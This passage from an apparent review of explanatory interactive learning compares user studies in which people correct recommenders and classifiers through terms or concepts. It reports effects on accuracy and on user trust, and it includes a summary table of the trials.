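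*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) made a stricter comparison. Its recommender shows four terms under each paper to explain why it chose that paper, and users can ask for more or less of each term. When a user does so, the recommender finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent, averages their encodings, adds the average to the training data as a single liked or disliked paper, and retrains. The method therefore works on a neural network that has no internal unit for the term.

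Twenty-one people each built two feeds on a topic of their choice, one with the terms and one by rating only whole papers. They started from the same three papers both times and had up to ten minutes. Afterwards they rated a mixed list of recommendations without knowing which system had produced each one. The feeds built with terms scored slightly worse on both measures of quality, though neither difference was statistically significant. People gave about the same total number of ratings with each system, so the terms did not save them much effort.

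Ten participants complained about the quality of the terms, and five of them found the terms too general. The design also gave users less and less to respond to, because the explanations were made of the most influential terms. If a user approved of "fairness", papers about fairness rose to the top, and "fairness" then appeared in their explanations too. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing terms partly at random, which made the explanations more useful for corrections but less faithful to the model.

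Feedback on terms did help a little when users had rated few papers. Lee and colleagues reran the recommender on records from 30 feeds that members of the public had built. Adding the users' feedback raised NDCG from 0.884 to 0.899 with two rated papers, and from 0.908 to 0.913 with ten. EluciDebug's corrections also helped most when labels were scarce.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender already in use that keeps an editable list of the user's interests in plain language and gives the user's edits lasting priority over what it infers. This meets Kulesza and colleagues' demand that a system always honour corrections. Lee and colleagues' recommender also honoured corrections, so strongly that four participants asked for a weaker effect, but its recommendations did not improve as a result.

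### Removing concepts from a classifier

A classifier gives better results when people remove its faulty concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked people to choose concepts to delete from a Post-hoc CBM whose training data no longer matched the data it would be used on. According to Furby and colleagues, these choices worked better than random deletions and only slightly worse than fine-tuning the model or having a program pick the most helpful deletions.

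In Enouen and Galhotra's trial, six computer science graduate students rejected concepts from two kinds of model on two datasets. Retraining with CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points, but simply deleting the same concepts made the Post-hoc CBM worse. As in the email study, whether the feedback helped or harmed depended on the algorithm that applied it.

The students also had a lot of help. Their instructions explained spurious concepts with the example of wolves in snow, and mentioned that the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to the word list. Someone using a classifier at work would have to suspect a problem before looking for one. The trial therefore shows that people can recognise a confounder when asked to, which is easier than discovering it unprompted.

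### Trust that does not follow accuracy

Corrections and explanations also affect how much people trust a model, and can do so even when its predictions stay the same. In Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, 17 students watched three sessions of a program being trained on three-by-three-pixel images. The students knew the rule, which was that both top corners had to be white. In every session the program got the first three images wrong and the last two right, and only the explanations differed.

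Without explanations, 65% of students believed that the program had learned to classify the images correctly, compared with 76% when the explanations settled on the top corners and 29% when they never did. Wrong explanations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. Explanations of both kinds also made students less curious. Without them, 82% wanted to test the program on ten more images, compared with 71% after right explanations and 41% after wrong ones. Most students who had seen wrong explanations seem to have already made up their minds about the program.

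Trust changed in the appropriate direction here, but the students knew the rule and could see at once when an explanation was wrong. The people in Lee and colleagues' trial had no such rule to check against. Of the 21 participants, 17 said they trusted the recommender with terms more than the one without, 18 were more confident that it was not missing relevant papers, and all felt they had more control. Yet in the blind ratings, they did not prefer the recommendations it made.

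Some of this may be reasonable, since people can value control for its own sake. But it means a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that her corrections worked. A user who feels she has fixed the model is also likely to stop checking it, which is a practical problem for XIL.

### When do corrections help?

The table puts these trials beside that of EluciDebug, whose users corrected an email classifier by changing the weights of words.

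| What people corrected | People | What the correction changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts in skin photographs | 12 | One answer | No significant gain |
| Concepts in blackjack hands | 104 | One answer | No significant gain |
| Image regions in bird photographs | 18 | One answer | No significant gain |
| Terms in a paper recommender | 21 | Future recommendations | No significant gain in blind ratings |
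| Concepts in a list of interests | 20 | Future recommendations | Better than before; gain not significantly larger than without concepts |
| Concepts in image classifiers | 6 | The classifier | Worst-group accuracy up 5 to 26 points |
| Words in an email classifier | 77 | The classifier | F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 with labels only |

None of the trials in which a correction changed only the model's answer on one case found a significant gain in accuracy, while most of the other trials found some improvement. This may be because a dermatologist who sees that the model has missed a "plaque" will take the plaque into account whether or not she moves the slider to correct it. The correction helps her only if the model's new answer is right and changes her mind. A correction that changes the model itself can also improve its predictions on pictures she never sees.

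But the trials also differ in that those on single answers measured people's decisions, whereas those of classifiers measured the model's predictions. A better model might not lead to better decisions, because the blackjack players often ignored advice that was right 99% of the time.

Corrections also look more effective when compared with an uncorrected model than with another use of the same person's time, such as rating papers, or with a program that does the same job. CBDebug did slightly better on the birds when a language model, rather than a person, chose the concepts. EluciDebug's users beat people who only supplied labels, but that lead disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words.

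General expertise seems to matter less than whether the user knows something the model lacks and can express it in the units provided. The dermatologists and the machine-learning experts gained nothing measurable from their corrections. Untrained people on Prolific, however, helped Bontempelli and colleagues improve a bird classifier by telling birds from branches, which anyone can do. Similarly, a researcher is the best judge of which papers interest her.

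Corrections also need a model with faults to fix. The waterbird classifier had a large, systematic fault, so one person's rejections could improve its predictions on thousands of pictures. The accurate blackjack model had almost no faults, and the bird classifier that people guided by hand already relied mostly on the right part of the picture. Separating these explanations would require a trial in which people correct the same faulty model, with half of the corrections changing one answer and half retraining the model. Another group would spend the same time labelling examples.
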